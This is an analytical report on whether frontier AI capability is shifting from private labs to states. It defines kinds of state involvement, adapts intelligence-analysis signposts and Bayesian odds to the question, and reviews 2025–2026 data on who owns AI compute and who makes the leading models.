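# Signs that frontier AI capability is moving from private firms to states

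## What it means for firms or states to hold frontier AI capability

Frontier AI capability is the ability to build and run the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Since 2024 a handful of private firms have had it, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Chinese company DeepSeek. People in the field call these firms frontier labs and their best systems frontier models. Governments have bought the models, reviewed them, restricted their use and occasionally threatened the firms that make them. To judge whether capability is moving from the firms to governments, one has to define what would move, because a government can gain considerable power over a lab without being able to run its models, or buy shares in a lab without knowing what it is training.

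### How a lab makes a model

A lab starts with data, mostly text, code and images, and compute, the processing capacity measured in chips, arithmetic operations (FLOP) or electrical power. In a training run, many thousands of chips process the data for weeks or months. The model predicts the next piece of a text, and the software measures the error and slightly adjusts each of the model's billions of internal numbers, called weights. After this first stage, called pretraining, the lab trains the model further to follow instructions, use tools and refuse some requests. Staff then test the model, and managers decide whether to release it.

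Developers release models in two ways. Most American labs keep the weights on their own or a cloud provider's machines and let customers send queries over the internet, so the lab can change the terms or cut a customer off. Other developers publish the weights. Anyone with enough compute can then run the model, and nobody can recall it.

Frontier AI capability in this sense consists of compute, weights, skilled staff, money and authority over release, which do not all transfer together. Weights are by far the easiest to move. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) contrasts them with nuclear capability because they can spread around the world within hours. But a set of weights is fixed when training ends, and whoever copies it gets one model without the means to make the next.

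Those means are mostly people and compute. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal argues that the ability to develop new models and the understanding of their strengths and weaknesses are found mainly inside the frontier labs. He writes that the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI computing clusters in May 2025, and China was second with 15 percent. These shares are based on where the clusters are located, not on whether a firm or a government owns them.

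Private investment in AI far exceeds public funding. According to Segal, the US government put roughly $3.3 billion into nondefense AI research and development in fiscal 2025, while private American investment was more than $109 billion in 2024. The comparison leaves out military research, but only a very large hidden defense program would close the gap. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts the private total for 2025 at $285.9 billion and adds that labs that borrow far ahead of their earnings depend on the market's continued confidence.

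In the United States, firms still hold most of the authority over training and releasing models. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he presented the delay as a choice to meet a higher standard, not a response to any incident. He also asked for a law requiring government agencies, or testers they license, to examine commercial models. The law would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching progress in safety. This would move authority to the state but leave the compute, weights, staff and money with the firms.

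### Possession, access, control and visibility

Suppose an intelligence agency is interested in a lab's newest model. If its analysts query the model through a cloud service, the agency has access, meaning it can use a model that someone else holds and can withdraw. If a law lets the agency forbid the model's release, the agency has control, which is the power to decide what a firm trains, releases or withholds, whoever owns the firm. It has this power even if its analysts have never used the model. The agency has possession only if it holds the weights, on machines it commands and with people who can run them, because only then can it keep using the model without the firm's cooperation. If the lab only sends the agency its test results and the size of its computing clusters, the agency has visibility, meaning it knows what the firm has built and what the model can do but has no power over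 the firm's decisions.

Holding frontier AI capability can mean being able to run the current model or, in a stronger sense, being able to build the next one. To run the current model, a government needs a copy of the weights and a suitable data center. To build its successor, it also needs data, far more compute and a research staff that knows how. People who speak loosely of governments "taking" AI often assume that a government able to run a model could also build the next one.

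It can be hard to tell whether a government holds an AI capability or only has access to it. In July 2025, according to Fried's essay for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, Anthropic became the first frontier lab permitted to deploy its models on classified American government networks. This gave the government access only, because the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's limits on the model's use, and Anthropic refused to lift them when the Pentagon asked in early 2026. Wherever the servers are, an agency holds the capability only if it could keep the model running, repair it and eventually replace it after the firm withdrew.

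Governments often control AI models they do not possess. Washington Examiner's *America's AI edge is trust. China is betting we'll squander it* (2026) describes a US government directive of June 12, 2026, that told Anthropic to suspend access for foreign nationals. Anthropic then disabled two of its models worldwide, but the government did not gain the ability to run them. China exercises this kind of control routinely. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, reports that every public-facing AI service there must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before deployment, and that more than 700 generative models had done so by the end of 2025.

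Visibility is the easiest of the four for a government to obtain, but it is also easy to lose. President Biden's executive order of 2023 required developers of large models to share the results of their safety tests. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes that order as the only binding federal rule aimed specifically at frontier AI development, and President Trump's administration had by then revoked it. Its successor, an executive order of June 2026, is voluntary. It gives labs a 30-day channel for letting the government examine models before release and expressly does not create a license. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an essay of the same month, calls the result "state access without formal state control". By the definitions above, this is mainly visibility, with some early access for agencies that want to use the models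 as well as test them.

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that frontier AI has no single center of control, because no organization holds the whole chain from the model to the compute, the application and the deployment. The June 2026 dispute supports this. According to public reporting cited by The Cairo Review, Amazon's cloud division, which hosts Anthropic's models, alerted officials to a possible way around one model's safeguards. A cloud company can therefore have some of the visibility and control that might otherwise be attributed only to the lab or the state.

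### Why ownership is a separate matter

Ownership means holding shares, and the rights that come with shares depend on their terms. Kim's newspaper column *Why we need a TVA for AI* mentions two contrasting proposals. One would distribute AI profits to citizens through publicly held nonvoting shares, which would give the public part ownership of a firm but no say in its decisions. The other would give governments a golden share, a special share with a veto they could use when public safety is at stake. A single golden share could give a government more control than a large block of ordinary stock.

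The US government has recently become a large corporate shareholder. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 deals involving stock or warrants since the start of Trump's second term, at a cost of around $30 billion. The government's largest holding in the chip industry is a 9.9 percent stake in Intel, which it bought in August 2025 for $8.9 billion. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the purchase did not include a seat on Intel's board, though CoinGape is a cryptocurrency news site and not a strong source. If that is right, the government gained a large financial interest in Intel but very little influence over how it is run.

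Nvidia, whose chips train most frontier models, shows the reverse. In 2026, its board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive less than two weeks after dismissing him. The government owned no part of the company, but Mint's *'Maybe I should do it'* reports that the board acted "allegedly under intense lobbying from the Trump White House". The allegation is unproven, though Trump did say publicly that he felt strongly about Huang's return. If his pressure changed the directors' minds, a government with no shares influenced a decision that most minority shareholders could not.

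*OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, floated the idea of each leading AI company giving a 5 percent stake to an American public fund. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reported on October 1 that Trump had told TIME magazine he "might" take stakes in the two companies. Asked in the same interview about nationalizing the frontier labs, he flatly said no, according to TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*. The two answers are consistent, because a 5 percent holding would give the public a share of the gains but would not by itself give the state the weights, the researchers or a veto.

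### Soft nationalization

In ordinary nationalization, the state takes over a private firm entirely, gaining both ownership and control. Two AI governance researchers, Cheng and Katzke, proposed the term "soft nationalization" for a process in which the American government uses a widening set of policy levers to increase its control over what frontier labs do and how their models are used, without taking full ownership. They list thirteen groups of levers, most of which run from mild to severe. Oversight, for instance, ranges from monitoring to permanent government liaisons inside the lab, modeled on the inspectors whom the nuclear regulator stations at power plants. Compute levers range from reporting of large clusters to government ownership of some or all of them, and shareholding levers range from a minority stake to a full buyout.

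They wrote partly to rebut a forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that Washington would gather all frontier research into one government program like the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. They think this unlikely. American officials tend to credit private competition for the country's lead and would fear losing it. The industry is also far larger than nuclear physics was in the 1940s, with more than $1 trillion of private funding by their figure, and more tied up with other businesses, since some labs sit inside companies that depend on them. Seizing the labs would therefore provoke enormous legal and political resistance. Above all, they think a takeover is unnecessary. For national security, a government wants to control certain uses, such as cyber operations and weapons, and to deny rivals the technology, and it can do both with a combination of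 policy tools at much lower cost. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* reaches a similar conclusion from the history of nuclear power and space launch.

The strength of this argument depends on how alarmed one expects officials to become. The legal and financial obstacles matter to a government that regards AI as an important industry, but a government convinced that one lab was close to a decisive weapon would probably find the money and legal authority it needed. Cheng and Katzke allow for this and treat full nationalization as a possible last resort. They also concede a second weakness, that the term would cover most regulated industries if it were applied to every reporting rule and procurement contract. It is useful only for describing growth in actual control.

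Some of their opponents want a single project rather than just predict one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sets out an American-led partnership of allied governments and firms that would come to conduct most, perhaps all, of the largest training runs. Makers of the most advanced chips would sell to it first, or eventually to it alone, and private developers would join the partnership or confine themselves to smaller models. According to the paper, the partnership would provide better security against foreign spies and more legitimacy than companies can offer, but it would also bring more bureaucracy and reduce the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to perhaps one.

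### A staged path, and what could speed it up

The Cairo Review essay lays out gradual control as a sequence of stages for Washington. The right-hand column below restates each stage in the terms defined above.

| Stage | Typical measures | What the state gains |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Mandatory reporting, model evaluations, disclosure of large computing clusters, incident reports | Knowledge of what firms have built |
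| Conditional permission | Access to training runs, limits on certain deployments and on the release of weights, approved-user schemes | Control, mostly over release |
| Operational integration | Classified development, military dependence on the models, government direction of computing capacity, secure facilities | Deeper access, and some of the means of possession |
| Takeover | Hard nationalization, after the earlier stages disappoint or a crisis strikes | Ownership and control, and possession if the staff stay |

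The author expects the process to stop short of the last row, a takeover, which would raise questions of compensation, intellectual property, antitrust and constitutional law that no administration could resolve quickly. The author thinks a regime like the one for defense contractors is more likely, with private owners, security clearances and government priority in an emergency.

The scheme describes the levels of state involvement well, but in places events have not followed its order. Anthropic's models were on classified networks, an early form of operational integration, almost a year before the voluntary testing channel of June 2026, which belongs to the earlier stage of visibility. The directive of June 12 restricted a deployment although no law required labs to report on their training. Governments evidently take whatever access or control a particular dispute or contract makes available.

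According to the essay, four triggers could push Washington toward operational integration or beyond. The first is a model that crosses a widely recognized threshold in cyber operations, biology, autonomous research or strategic planning, especially if its own developer calls general release unsafe. Anthropic came close to this when it gave Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, only to selected organizations. The second is loss of visibility, where officials learn of a major training run too late or cannot evaluate it themselves. The third is military dependence, because armed forces that rely on a model for targeting or logistics will demand assured access and the right to override the vendor. The fourth is a geopolitical shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough or the discovery that a rival has evaded limits on compute by using clusters abroad.

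### Whether control can become capability

All of these stages measure what a government may do to firms. The main objection to reading them as a transfer of capability is that a government can have extensive power over firms, including the power to block a release, and still be unable to train a model itself. The Cairo Review makes this point about China, where the state can command cooperation far more easily than in the United States, but "compulsion is not the same as frontier performance". A nationalized lab that lost its best researchers could fall behind even with privileged access to state compute. On this view, growing control might weaken the capability that the state hopes to acquire.

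A government that is frightened enough can turn control over frontier AI into possession of it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* describes one way this could happen. A government that monopolized the necessary computing resources could in effect ban frontier training outside its own project, without nationalizing any company. Researchers who wanted to work at the frontier would have to join that project, and the new weights would be created on government machines.

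The strength of the reply depends on whether possession means running an existing model or being able to build its successor. Running an existing model is easy, because copying weights takes hours and a government with a secure data center and a few cleared engineers could be using them soon after. But the weights lose value quickly. Amodei estimates in the WPXI report that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A state that seized the best weights but could not build a successor might therefore have a second-rank model within a year, unless it also stopped its rivals. Building a successor takes researchers who are willing to stay, and a government cannot guarantee that by issuing an order. A government that wanted to turn control into lasting possession would have to prepare years ahead, with its own data centers,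 cleared staff and an established way of obtaining weights, and much of that preparation would be hard to hide.

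## What makes an event good evidence of a shift

Outsiders trying to tell whether a government is preparing to hold frontier AI would have to distinguish its preparations from a much larger number of contracts, orders, threats and speeches, many of which governments would produce even if firms kept the capability permanently. Military planners and intelligence analysts have faced the same problem for decades, and their methods apply fairly well to AI.

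### Signposts and warning indicators

The research institute RAND developed one such method for the US Army around the end of the Cold War, when no single forecast seemed safe to plan on. The method, described in *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993), starts with the assumptions behind an existing plan and identifies those that events could overturn within the planning period. A signpost is an event or threshold that clearly indicates a change in how vulnerable such an assumption is. Dewar's later book of the same title gives the example of a dinner on a restaurant patio, where the plan assumes good weather and a forecast of rain that morning is the signpost. For frontier AI, the corresponding assumption is that private firms will keep building and holding the best models.

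The RAND report describes how the oil company Shell used signposts when considering a very expensive platform in the Troll gas field. The investment assumed a stable gas price, which depended partly on an informal European agreement that no more than 35 percent of Europe's oil and gas would come from the Soviet Union. Shell's planners asked what would have to happen in Moscow for that limit to fall. They named possible leaders of a reform movement, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan, and in 1985 Gorbachev made Aganbegyan his chief economic adviser. The planners had chosen their signs beforehand, so they could not pick them afterwards to suit a conclusion.

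Signs this clear are rare in politics. Dewar and colleagues imagined a future in which the United Nations replaced the United States as the world's policeman. A single UN intervention would not prove that shift, and in their view even interventions in all of the next seven conflicts would leave some doubt. They advise planners to collect evidence for and against the shift and judge it together. Technological change was easier to follow because weapons demonstrations and deployments are visible and follow a roughly known schedule. In AI, a state data center full of running chips is likewise easier to confirm than a government's influence over a lab's decisions, which can usually be interpreted in several ways.

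According to The Steady State's *Indicators In Intelligence Analysis*, structured lists of indicators became an established tool of intelligence analysis during the Cold War, when American analysts were looking for signs of Soviet aggression. Pherson Associates' *Indicators* (2012), a set of training slides, defines an indicator as a set of observable conditions that would be very unlikely to occur together unless the thing in question were happening. The slides give the example of an illegal drug laboratory: darkened windows, exhaust fans running in cold weather, high electricity bills and bulk purchases of acetone. An innocent household might show any one of these signs but is unlikely to show all four.

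### Four tests

Pherson Associates says indicators should be observable, valid, reliable, stable and unique, and insists that they be specific. For AI, these requirements reduce to four tests.

An event is observable if people outside the government and the firm can see it or its traces, such as a budget line, a court filing or a construction permit. A president's private intention to take over a lab is not observable.

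An event is specific if two observers would agree on whether it has happened. For example, "An order with legal force stops a named lab from releasing a named model" is specific enough, but "Washington tightens its grip on the labs" is too vague.

An event is reliable evidence of a shift if its source is trustworthy and the event is hard to stage. Dewar and colleagues prefer signs that are difficult to misrepresent, and they compare signs that are easy to misrepresent to a buyer's insistence that an offer is final. For example, a minister who promises a national model may be bargaining with suppliers. Thousands of chips running in a government building are stronger evidence because they would be expensive to set up as a bluff.

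The last test, and the one people most often skip, is whether the event is more likely under one hypothesis than under its rival. The intelligence manual *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* gives the example of a fever, which is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness, because so many illnesses cause it. The manual recommends a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. The analyst checks how well each item fits every hypothesis, then discards the items that fit all of them. A government's purchase of chatbot subscriptions for its civil servants is observable, specific and easy to verify, but it would happen whether firms or states were going to hold the best models, so the analyst would discard it.

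### Bayes' rule with numbers

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, turns this last test into arithmetic. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, describes how CIA analysts experimented with its odds form:

revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how probable one hypothesis seems relative to its rival before the event. The event's likelihood ratio, or diagnostic value, is its probability if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival is true. If troop movements to a border are twice as likely before a war as in peacetime, the ratio is 2. A ratio of 1 doesn't change the odds, and a ratio below 1 favors the rival.

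Suppose one hypothesis is that states will be the main holders of frontier AI capability by the end of 2030, and the rival hypothesis is that private firms will be. The numbers in this example are illustrative. The first hypothesis starts with a probability of 10 percent, which means odds of 1 to 9, or about 0.11.

Suppose an official publicly threatening a lab with compulsion has a 90 percent chance of happening by the end of 2028 if states are on their way to holding the capability, and a 60 percent chance if they are not, since governments also threaten firms they have no plan to replace. The ratio is 90/60, or 1.5, so such a threat would raise the odds from about 0.11 to about 0.17, or the probability from 10 percent to about 14 percent.

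A government paying for a frontier training run and carrying it out on its own machines with its own staff would be stronger evidence. We assume a 60 percent chance of this by the same date if capability is moving to states, and 2 percent if it is not. The ratio is then 30, the odds rise to 3.33, and the probability becomes about 77 percent. Passing 50 percent with independent events of ratio 1.5 would take six of them.

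Actual intelligence items tend to be weak evidence because they are almost as likely if the hypothesis is false as if it is true. Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* describes how a CIA office applied Bayes' rule to the Middle East in the 1970s. In its sample calculation, an analyst gives a 10 percent probability to an Israeli offensive against Syria within 30 days. Israel's finance minister then says that the economy is one of war and scarcity. The analyst thinks this remark is 99 percent likely if an attack is planned and 80 percent likely if not, so the probability rises only to 12 percent.

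The same formula applies to events that fail to happen. If no official had threatened a lab by the end of 2028, the ratio would be 10/40, or 0.25, and the probability would fall from 10 percent to below 3. If no government had carried out its own training run, the ratio would be 40/98 and the probability would fall only to about 4 percent. The weaker sign is therefore more informative when it is missing, because a state on its way to holding the capability would almost certainly have quarreled with a lab at some point. People rarely calculate the effect of missing events. Schweitzer observes that news reports cover changes and seldom mention that things have stayed the same. His office sometimes asked analysts how likely it was that *only* the reported events would occur under each hypothesis.

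### Counting one quarrel three times

Multiplying ratios is valid only if each event adds evidence that the earlier ones did not. For example, one newspaper might report a defense ministry's demand for unrestricted use of a model, a second the lab's refusal, and a third an official's angry reply. An observer who treats these as three independent events, each with a ratio of 1.5, multiplies the odds by 3.375 and arrives at about 27 percent. If they are three accounts of one quarrel, the correct figure is still 14 percent.

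The CIA office told analysts who thought that two or more items overlapped to rate only one of them. A more exact approach is to ask how likely the later event is given the earlier one. Once a ministry has made a demand and a lab has refused, an angry reply is likely whichever hypothesis is true, so its ratio is close to 1. If the ministry then seizes the lab's servers, the seizure is new evidence, because most quarrels do not end that way.

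Repetition in the press can also make one report look like several independent ones. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) warns analysts about this circular reporting and tells them to judge the quality of information separately from the reputation of whoever passes it on, since an excellent source can pass on third-hand material. For instance, many readers learned of Sam Altman's reported idea of giving the public a 5 percent stake in each leading AI company through sites relaying a single newspaper's story, so ten such articles should count as one piece of evidence.

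Some statements also change the outcome they seem to predict. Zlotnick discusses President Kennedy's public warnings in 1962 against placing Soviet missiles in Cuba. Kennedy issued them to keep the missiles out, but a mechanical analyst would raise the odds of missiles because such warnings were more likely if missiles were coming. Zlotnick advises imagining even odds before the statement and asking directly what they would be after it. Altman's idea should be treated the same way. It might show that the industry expects the state to intervene, but it would also make a larger intervention less likely if a small public stake satisfied officials.

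### Where the starting probability comes from

The 10 percent in the example is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. The table applies the same evidence to three different starting points.

| Starting probability | After one event of ratio 1.5 | After three independent events of ratio 1.5 | After one event of ratio 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 6% | 38% |
| 10% | 14% | 27% | 77% |
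| 30% | 39% | 59% | 93% |

Two people can therefore agree entirely about what an event means and still disagree about whether a shift is probable. Strong evidence narrows that gap in practice, because even the skeptic in the top row ends up taking the possibility seriously, while weak evidence leaves everyone's view roughly unchanged.

Expert opinion may provide a better starting figure. Schweitzer cites a 1937 study in which Frank Klingberg asked 220 people knowledgeable about world affairs to estimate the probability of war within ten years for 88 pairs of states. Their answers matched the alignments and order of entry in the Second World War quite well.

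*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes four scenarios that could serve as competing hypotheses. In a US National Project, the American government races to build advanced AI and to control its development worldwide. In Light-Touch, private firms continue with little interference, much as they did when the paper appeared. The other two are an internationally agreed halt to frontier development and a standoff in which countries slow one another down by threatening sabotage. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors the halt. They expect governments to become more involved as AI gains military and economic importance, and write that they have seen no credible account of how Light-Touch could remain stable.

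This is a judgment about direction, without a percentage, so it cannot replace the 10 percent. More state involvement also does not have to end with states holding the capability. Under a halt, governments would have enormous control over AI, but nobody, public or private, would be training new frontier models. A rule requiring the registration of large chip clusters is as consistent with a halt as with a national project, so it could help rule out Light-Touch without showing that the state was about to become a developer.

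A numerical forecast would also need to be about the right outcome. If forecasters put a 5 percent chance on Washington nationalizing a frontier lab by 2030, that figure would be about state ownership, which may not give the state possession of frontier capability and is not the only way to get it. Suppose states would become the main holders of that capability in 60 percent of cases with nationalization and 4 percent of cases without it. The starting probability of a shift to states would then be 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.04, or about 7 percent, and more than half of it would come from cases without nationalization.

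It is easy to trust numbers like these too much. Schweitzer reports that people constantly read more precision into the figures than the analysts intended. The arithmetic is most useful for ranking events and exposing double counting. It is not precise enough to settle whether the true probability is 14 percent or 16.

### A scale with five steps

Diagnostic value measures how much we can infer about the future from an event. The table below gives a separate five-step scale for how far a government has already gone in using a particular power. The scale is this report's own and is not established in the literature.

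| Step | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Latent | The power or plan exists, but the government has not invoked it | A law that would allow officials to requisition chips, or an announced project without a budget |
| Threatened | Officials tell a firm or an industry that they may use the power | A minister warns a lab that the government can compel it to cooperate |
| Used once | The government exercises the power in a particular case | The US directive of June 2026 that told Anthropic to suspend access for foreign nationals |
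| Routine | The government exercises the power regularly, under settled procedures | China's security assessments and filings for public AI services |
| Substituting | The state could carry on without the firm | A ministry keeps a frontier model running, and can train its successor, after the lab withdraws |

The gap between the last two steps is much larger than the gaps between the others. Only "substituting" means that the state possesses the capability itself. Some signposts, such as government reviews, can hardly reach that step, because reviewing doesn't give a state a training cluster.

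Each signpost needs two grades, one for the highest step it has ever reached and one for where it stands now, because a grade can fall as well as rise. On a cautious reading, mandatory reporting of safety tests reached "used once" under President Biden's 2023 order. That order has since been revoked, so the present grade is "latent," assuming a president could issue a similar one again. The present grade shows that the power is no longer in use, and the highest grade records that the government once found the means and the will to use it.

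Zlotnick gives a more general reason for keeping the grades apart. He writes that a hypothesis about Soviet policy in January is not quite the same as a hypothesis about Soviet policy in February, and that evidence about a government's current intentions loses value as the government makes new decisions. To account for this, the CIA office periodically dropped old items and recalculated from a fixed span of recent evidence. If a question has a deadline, such as 2030, the passing of time is also evidence, because a state that has not yet begun has fewer years left to build anything.

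How a measure ends also matters. If a new administration withdraws an order because it prefers a different policy, the next one can reinstate it. If a court rules that the government never had the authority, the signpost no longer receives a grade until the legislature acts. If officials lift a restriction because the firm has given them what they wanted, the grade falls even though the state's influence may have grown.

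### What signposts miss

Secret programs are the most obvious gap in what outsiders can see. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* warns against rejecting the possibility of deception because no evidence of it has appeared, since a well-run deception would leave none. In the earlier example, the absence of a visible government training run lowered the probability of a shift from 10 percent to about 4. If half of all such runs would be secret, outsiders would have only a 30 percent chance of seeing one even if a shift were underway, and seeing none would lower the probability only to about 7 percent. The possibility of secrecy weakens the evidence against a hidden project, but it is not evidence that one exists.

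Governments can also learn which signs outsiders are watching, which Pherson Associates list as a standing problem with indicators. An agency that wanted to avoid attention could move its spending into a classified budget. Physical traces are harder to hide. Like the drug laboratory, a frontier training run uses a conspicuous amount of electricity and needs bulk supplies, in this case chips. It also needs well-known researchers, whose colleagues would notice if they left a lab. An existing model is much easier to hide, because its weights fit on ordinary storage and running it takes far less equipment than training it did.

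The scale's orderly steps could mislead in a crisis, when a government might go from holding latent powers to using several of them within days. The Bayesian method's record gives little reassurance that it would catch such a change. Schweitzer concedes that his office had correctly predicted only non-events. None of the wars it was watching for broke out during the period studied, so nobody learned whether the method would have given warning. Zlotnick explains that non-events are easy to predict because on most days the next week resembles the present one.

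He also describes how evidence can lose its value just before a crisis peaks. Suppose a large country threatens a small neighbor, then moves troops to the border. Analysts have already ruled out that it will leave its neighbor alone, but they can still believe that it means to apply pressure without invading. Troops at the border are almost as likely in that case as before an invasion, so the ratio is near 1 and the odds hardly move. Soft nationalization could create the same problem for people watching the labs. After a series of threats and restrictions, another harsh order would fit a government that wanted obedient private firms about as well as one that was about to take their models. Observers can avoid this problem by deciding early which events mere pressure would not require, such as officials copying weights onto government machines or putting a lab's researchers on the public payroll.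 A "latent" grade should not reassure anyone about the sort of emergency that could trigger a takeover.

Announcements cause the opposite error, a false alarm. In a sample exercise about whether Iraq would retaliate for an American bombing, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* gives Saddam Hussein's public statement no diagnostic value, because he might say one thing and do another. By the same reasoning, neither President Trump's flat "no" to nationalizing the labs nor a government's promise of a sovereign supercomputer should move the odds much. The promise puts the signpost at "latent." Appropriated money is better evidence, delivered chips are better still, and a completed training run might deserve a likelihood ratio of 30.

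Many policies strengthen firms and the state at once. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) bases a country's AI power on the total computing capacity available to it, and its sovereignty on how much of that capacity is its own rather than foreign. This works for comparing countries, but it counts a private lab's cluster and a ministry's cluster equally toward the national total. Detecting a shift from firms to states requires comparing their shares. If a government doubles its computing capacity from 10 units to 20 while domestic firms triple theirs from 90 to 270, the state has more capacity than before, but its share has fallen from 10 percent to about 7 percent.

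Quiet influence may be the hardest thing to detect. The slides from Pherson Associates list a decline in reports of gang violence as one sign that a single gang has come to dominate a neighborhood, because a gang without rivals has less reason to fight. Public disputes between governments and AI labs could similarly die down because the labs comply before anyone issues an order, but they could also die down because officials have lost interest. An observer who counted only threats and orders couldn't distinguish the two cases without also looking at what the labs had stopped doing.

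## How capability moved toward firms after 2024

In June 2023 the most powerful known AI supercomputer was in an American government laboratory. A year later Meta owned the largest one, and by March 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI did, with a machine about 14 times as powerful as the government's. Any later sign that capability is moving toward states has to be weighed against this shift toward firms, which also gave the firms new authority over who may use the best models.

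### Who owns the computing capacity

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 machines that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. Its data come from automated web searches in 12-day windows, company announcements and the Top500, a voluntary ranking of supercomputers. Each machine had to sit on one campus and have at least 1 percent of the performance of the leading machine at the time. The paper classes a machine as private if a company owned it, public if a government or university did, and mixed if it had joint owners or was a private project with more than a quarter of its funding from a government.

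By this count the private share of total performance rose from under 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60 percent to about 15. Part of the change therefore predates 2024. Public capacity also grew, but more slowly. *GPU Clusters*, a database from Epoch AI, the research institute where several of the paper's authors work, estimates that public capacity grew 1.8 times a year and private capacity 2.7 times. At those rates the ratio of private to public capacity grows by half every year. Pilz and colleagues attribute this to commercial demand, since companies build dozens of machines to serve millions of users as well as to train models, whereas governments build a few for research.

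The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, with about half of Meta's machines and none of Apple's. Since governments usually announce what they build, Pilz and colleagues think they may have understated the private share. That is reasonable for science laboratories and universities, but a search of public sources would miss classified machines. Chinese machines are also hard to count because their owners stopped submitting them to the Top500 in 2022, presumably to avoid scrutiny and American sanctions. Two Chinese-language analysts looked for machines by other means, but Pilz and colleagues redacted the method to protect their sources, so most readers cannot check it.

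Governments would need an enormous amount of secret computing capacity to match the private sector. The known machines together had roughly the capacity of 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, and the true world total was probably five to ten times larger. If that total was divided between public and private owners in the same proportions as the known machines, hidden government machines could close the gap only with at least 18 installations the size of xAI's, together drawing more than 5 gigawatts. But a government does not need to match the whole private sector to train a frontier model. One secret machine as large as xAI's would have tied for the largest in the world while raising the public share by only a few percentage points, so the shares are weak evidence against a single hidden project, even though they are good evidence against a general lead for states.

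Counting chips instead of machines avoids part of this problem, because even an undeclared machine contains chips that somebody sold. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates sales of the leading AI chips and assigns them to owners using financial filings, analysts' estimates and press reports. It estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Chinese customers, state and private together, owned just over 5 percent. The other 24 percent or so belonged to all other owners outside China, a group that combines governments with xAI and the smaller cloud companies, so the count gives no separate figure for governments.

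The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI cites an estimate that more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips were smuggled into China in 2024. That many chips could support a serious training run, though Google alone has the equivalent of about 5 million H100s.

Ownership also differs from use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute from cloud companies, so the organizations with the weights and the researchers are often not the ones with the machines. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what five labs were using in December 2025, in H100 equivalents:

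| Lab | Median estimate | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

OpenAI's figure was about 17 times what it had been two years earlier. Even so, Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to the frontier labs. A government could rent some of the rest, as any customer can, but a cloud company could withdraw that access.

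### Who makes the models

Industry's share of finished models is higher still. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models released in 2025, of which companies made 87, or 91.6 percent. Companies and universities jointly made five, a university made one, and other kinds of organization made two. OpenAI led with 19, followed by Google with 12 and Alibaba with 11.

The figures come from Epoch AI's list of models as of February 12, 2026. Epoch's staff select models by hand if they advanced the state of the art, had historical importance or attracted many citations. A small specialized model can therefore count as much as a frontier one, and the list cannot include a model that an intelligence agency trained in secret. The list has no category for governments, but it shows that they had almost no visible part in making the models that researchers considered important.

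Firms have also become more secretive. Developers released 80 of the 95 models without their training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size or training time of several of their largest models. Pilz and colleagues warn that governments may increasingly struggle to follow what the labs can do. They suggest requiring companies to report the performance of their largest machines, which would give governments back some of this information but no compute.

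### Anthropic decides who gets Mythos

The clearest case of a firm gaining authority came in April 2026, when Anthropic decided not to publicly release Claude Mythos Preview because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes how the company instead gave access to eleven outside organizations as launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which used the model to look for weaknesses in their own systems. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. Participants used the model through Anthropic's own service or those of three cloud companies, and did not receive the weights.

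On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, and the company said a successful attack on any of them could be catastrophic (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. By then the first partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws.

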